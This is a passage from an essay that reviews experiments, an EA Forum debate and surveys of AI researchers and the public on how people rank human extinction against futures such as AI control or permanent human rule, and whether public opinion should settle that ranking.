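Making people infertile does less harm than killing them, so H falls and more people should pass the threshold. The reminder draws attention to F, and the utopia makes F larger. It would be wrong to conclude from the basic version that most people don't care about the future. Under the formula, someone who thought losing the future was half as bad as killing all eight billion people would still say that the first difference was greater.

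Responses to the utopian version don't show which moral view people hold. That version mentions happiness, which matters on the total view, but it also states that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, a loss that would matter to someone who values ideal goods. It also guarantees recovery, whereas the reminder states only that recovery is possible. Some of the increase from 50% to 77% in Britain may therefore come from greater confidence that the survivors would recover.

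The second question also excluded anyone who ranked the three outcomes in a different order. In the basic British version, 44 of the 257 participants did so. Some of them may have thought extinction would be better than a world of grieving survivors, and a study of extinction should include that view. If we count everyone, the British shares fall to 19% for the basic version, 39% for the reminder and 67% for the utopia. The shares still rise across the three versions, but the share for the reminder is no longer at least half.

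People in the two public samples who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues take this as a hint that more people would agree with Parfit if they thought about it carefully. This is weak evidence because the test uses short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and people who are good at these may differ from others in many ways. The reminder to consider the long-term consequences provides better evidence because Schubert and colleagues chose at random who would read it, but it also reveals what the researchers think is important.

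The experiment compares extinction with a catastrophe from which humanity can recover. It doesn't include AI successors, permanent rulers or a comfortable life under a machine, so we can't use its results to infer how people would rank futures 2, 3 and 4. Researchers could study these with the same method, for example by describing a world in which everyone is healthy and nobody can ever remove the ruler, and telling half the participants that the ruler is an AI and the other half that it is a human. Any difference in how bad the two groups found this world would show how much people care about who is in charge. Describing the citizens as miserable instead of healthy would show how much participants care about wellbeing.

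### A vote on extinction and the quality of the future

In March 2025, the EA Forum held a debate week on a choice similar to the one between Surviving and Flourishing. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, invited users to place their avatars on a scale to show how strongly they agreed or disagreed that an extra worker or donation would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by making the futures in which we survive more valuable. A footnote explained that "our" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth.

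The wrap-up post, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image. The written comments are more informative than users' positions on the scale, because users with similar concerns interpreted the statement in opposite ways. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), William Kiely objected that the footnote completely changed the statement's meaning, because it meant that AI killing every human this century and then carrying on by itself wouldn't count as extinction. He ignored the footnote and agreed fairly strongly with the statement.

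Owen Cotton-Barratt followed the footnote. He thought that risks from AI deserved the most attention, but that even an AI that killed all humans would usually leave intelligent life behind. He therefore saw work on AI risk as mostly about improving futures in which "we" survive, and so disagreed with the statement. Another user suspected that he had read the scale backwards.

Tremlett considered changing the footnote so that replacement by morally valuable digital minds would count as survival, and replacement by an AI without consciousness or moral value as extinction. Cotton-Barratt didn't like this either, because people who disagree about what is valuable would disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct, and it would be unclear how to classify an AI civilisation with only a little moral value in one part of it. The same problem came up in classifying future 2, and here it affected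 which end of the scale people chose.

The votes also combined judgements about value with judgements about what anyone can achieve. One user thought improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much harder. Others agreed with the statement because they doubted anyone could predictably improve the distant future. One expected the far future to be bad on average and thought preventing extinction would lead to more of it. When asked why he didn't work to increase the risk of extinction, he answered that this would break good rules such as not lying or killing people.

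Even an exact count of the votes would therefore not have ranked the futures. jackva's more basic complaint, in *jackva's quick takes*, was that few projects clearly help with one of the two aims and not the other. jackva also worried that a public debate about trading extinction against other losses would make the community look out of touch to nearly everyone else who tries to do good. The last column of Schubert and colleagues' table gives some support to that worry. It covers people recruited through effective altruism and existential risk networks, who answered the basic question very differently from the public.

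### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 of them were eligible.

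In the best-known question, respondents estimate the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

The question groups futures 1, 2 and 3 together, so someone who expects a painless life under a machine and someone who expects everyone to die could both answer 10%. The word "similarly" also suggests that permanent disempowerment is about as bad as extinction, but whether it is as bad is one of the questions a ranking has to settle.

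AI Impacts has also asked researchers, "How good or bad for humans will High-Level Machine Intelligence be?" (2023 wording, quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*). The newest edition defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100% probability among several outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. In the 2023 edition, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

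Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave more than a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. Oddly, fewer (38%) gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Perhaps some researchers think permanent disempowerment wouldn't be extremely bad, although the difference could come from the wording. Because the latter question was about outcomes "for humans", a successionist who expected AI systems to replace us and live wonderfully should answer "extremely bad", even if he thought this would be the best thing that ever happened.

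Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts framed its extinction question. Katja Grace, who led all four editions of the survey, told critics in the *FAQ* that misunderstandings had made the surveys seem less robust than they are. The low response rate is a more serious limitation. In 2023, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but people worried about AI may still have been more likely to answer. The newest survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found researchers.

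Researchers' answers about specific dangers are relevant to Davidson's comparison of takeovers. About 70% were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations within the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. This doesn't mean that researchers think human rule would be worse than AI rule, because many may find the first danger more likely, given that governments already use AI for surveillance. Few respondents would have been thinking of permanent world rule.

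A smaller survey asked explicitly about the long run. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. AI's long-term effect on humanity was expected to be very or fairly good by 48.5%, somewhat negative by 19.4% and extremely negative by 9.7%. With so few respondents, each percentage could easily be several points off, and the 9.7% is only ten people.

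Choosing "fairly good" also requires people to average very different futures. One researcher might be sure that AI will make life slightly better. Another might expect a 90% chance of a wonderful future and a 10% chance of extinction. Both could choose "fairly good" but want different safety policies. AI Impacts avoids this problem by asking people to divide 100% among several outcomes.

Volunteers at public events can give much more extreme answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer to a question close to AI Impacts' was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. AI researchers in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be worried about AI risk already, but self-selection may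 not explain the whole gap. The audience also chose from ranges, answered a slightly different question and had seen over two more years of AI progress.

### What the public expects

In October 2025, the pollster YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. So at least 10% of the sample thought humans were likely to lose control of AI but did not think AI was likely to destroy humanity. These people seem to separate future 3 from futures 1 and 2, though the two questions don't show which future they would prefer.

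The answers also depend on whether the pollster mentions AI. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them options to choose from. Only 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% asteroids or other cosmic events.

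In 2023, YouGov asked a similar question in Britain but supplied a list of possible causes. AI did better than in the survey without a list, with 17% picking it, while climate change did worse, with 38%. People in the YouGov poll mostly chose two causes while people in the other survey named three, so we would expect lower percentages from the list. That makes the higher figure for AI more striking. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible when someone brings it up. They may also feel silly mentioning it unless the pollster already has.

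Neither survey contradicts the American one, because someone can think AI is fairly likely to destroy humanity and still name nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic as the three most likely causes. AI researchers show a similar pattern. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 of them in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words.

How pollsters summarise the answers can also affect how worried people seem. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%.

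AI experts are more hopeful than the public about AI's effects over the next twenty years. Portfolio reports that in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to affect the United States positively in that period. These answers don't tell us what either group expects in the long run, because a person might expect twenty years of unemployment and fraud followed by a thousand excellent years, or the reverse.

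In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI would make people take political action. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In a separate test with 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

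Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations may be right, but the message test can't distinguish between them. It also doesn't show that people consider unemployment worse than extinction. A father might think extinction would be far worse and still be more likely to sign a petition about his daughter's school, because he can picture what the petition would change. Trippenbach and colleagues also want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for the most effective message rather than the most serious danger.

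Questions about policy come closer to measuring preferences, but the same answer can reflect several different ones. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing its development. That majority could include people who want safety tests for chatbots and people who want every AI company to stop work immediately. It could also include people who fear an AI takeover and people who fear a president with an army of robots, and some regulations that would reassure the first group would alarm the second.

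### Whether public preferences should settle the ranking

The best reason to let the public decide is that these futures would affect everyone. Häggström's argument about consent applies if a government accepts a higher risk of permanent dictatorship to lower the risk of extinction. The government would be risking its citizens' lives and freedom, and they may reasonably want a say in the decision.

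Specialists also have no obvious claim to better moral judgement. Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key reason why people devote themselves to preventing it. If so, agreement within the field is weak evidence that the view is right, because the field attracts people who already hold it. Philosophers rely on intuitions too. If Parfit can reject a theory because the Repugnant Conclusion seems wrong to him, the intuitions of a thousand other people should presumably count for something.

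But the public's preference is often unclear. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when people read a reminder about the future. Defenders of public judgement could say that the second answer is better because it takes more into account. But another reminder might describe the survivors burying more than six billion people, which might lower the share again. Both reminders would be accurate, so whoever chose between them would strongly influence the result.

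Some preferences also rest on beliefs that could be false. The Americans in Schubert and colleagues' first study thought extinction was worse if they expected a better future. A voter might rank permanent AI control below extinction because she assumes the AI would torture people. If she learned that it would almost certainly treat them well, she might reverse her ranking without changing her values, and a poll would record this as a change in preference.

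Polls leave out many of those affected, including future generations, animals, and any AI systems that may turn out to be conscious. Future people could outnumber today's voters by trillions to one, and the total view counts them all. Even on the person-affecting view, people who will be born anyway matter, and they could have to live under whatever ruler today's voters accept. Majorities can also be wrong about what is moral, as when they accepted slavery.

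Voting might not even produce a ranking. Suppose the public divides into three equal groups, which rank three futures from best to worst:

- The first group wants people to survive and trusts machines more than dictators. It prefers AI control, then permanent rule by a few, then extinction.
- The second group wants humans to rule and would rather die out than serve a machine. It prefers permanent rule by a few, then extinction, then AI control.
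- The third group cares most about preventing cruelty and fears human rulers most of all. It prefers extinction, then AI control, then permanent rule by a few.

Two-thirds of people prefer AI control to rule by a few, two-thirds prefer rule by a few to extinction, and two-thirds prefer extinction to AI control. Each group ranks the three futures consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever future a government treated as the worst, most people would consider another one worse. This is a known problem with majority voting, and better polling wouldn't remove it.

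These objections are much stronger against using polls to find out which future is morally worst than against letting people vote on what their government does. A democracy can require public consent before anyone takes an enormous risk, even though the public may be mistaken. People who lose that vote can accept the result and keep arguing that the majority ranked the futures wrongly, much as opponents of slavery argued against majority opinion for generations.
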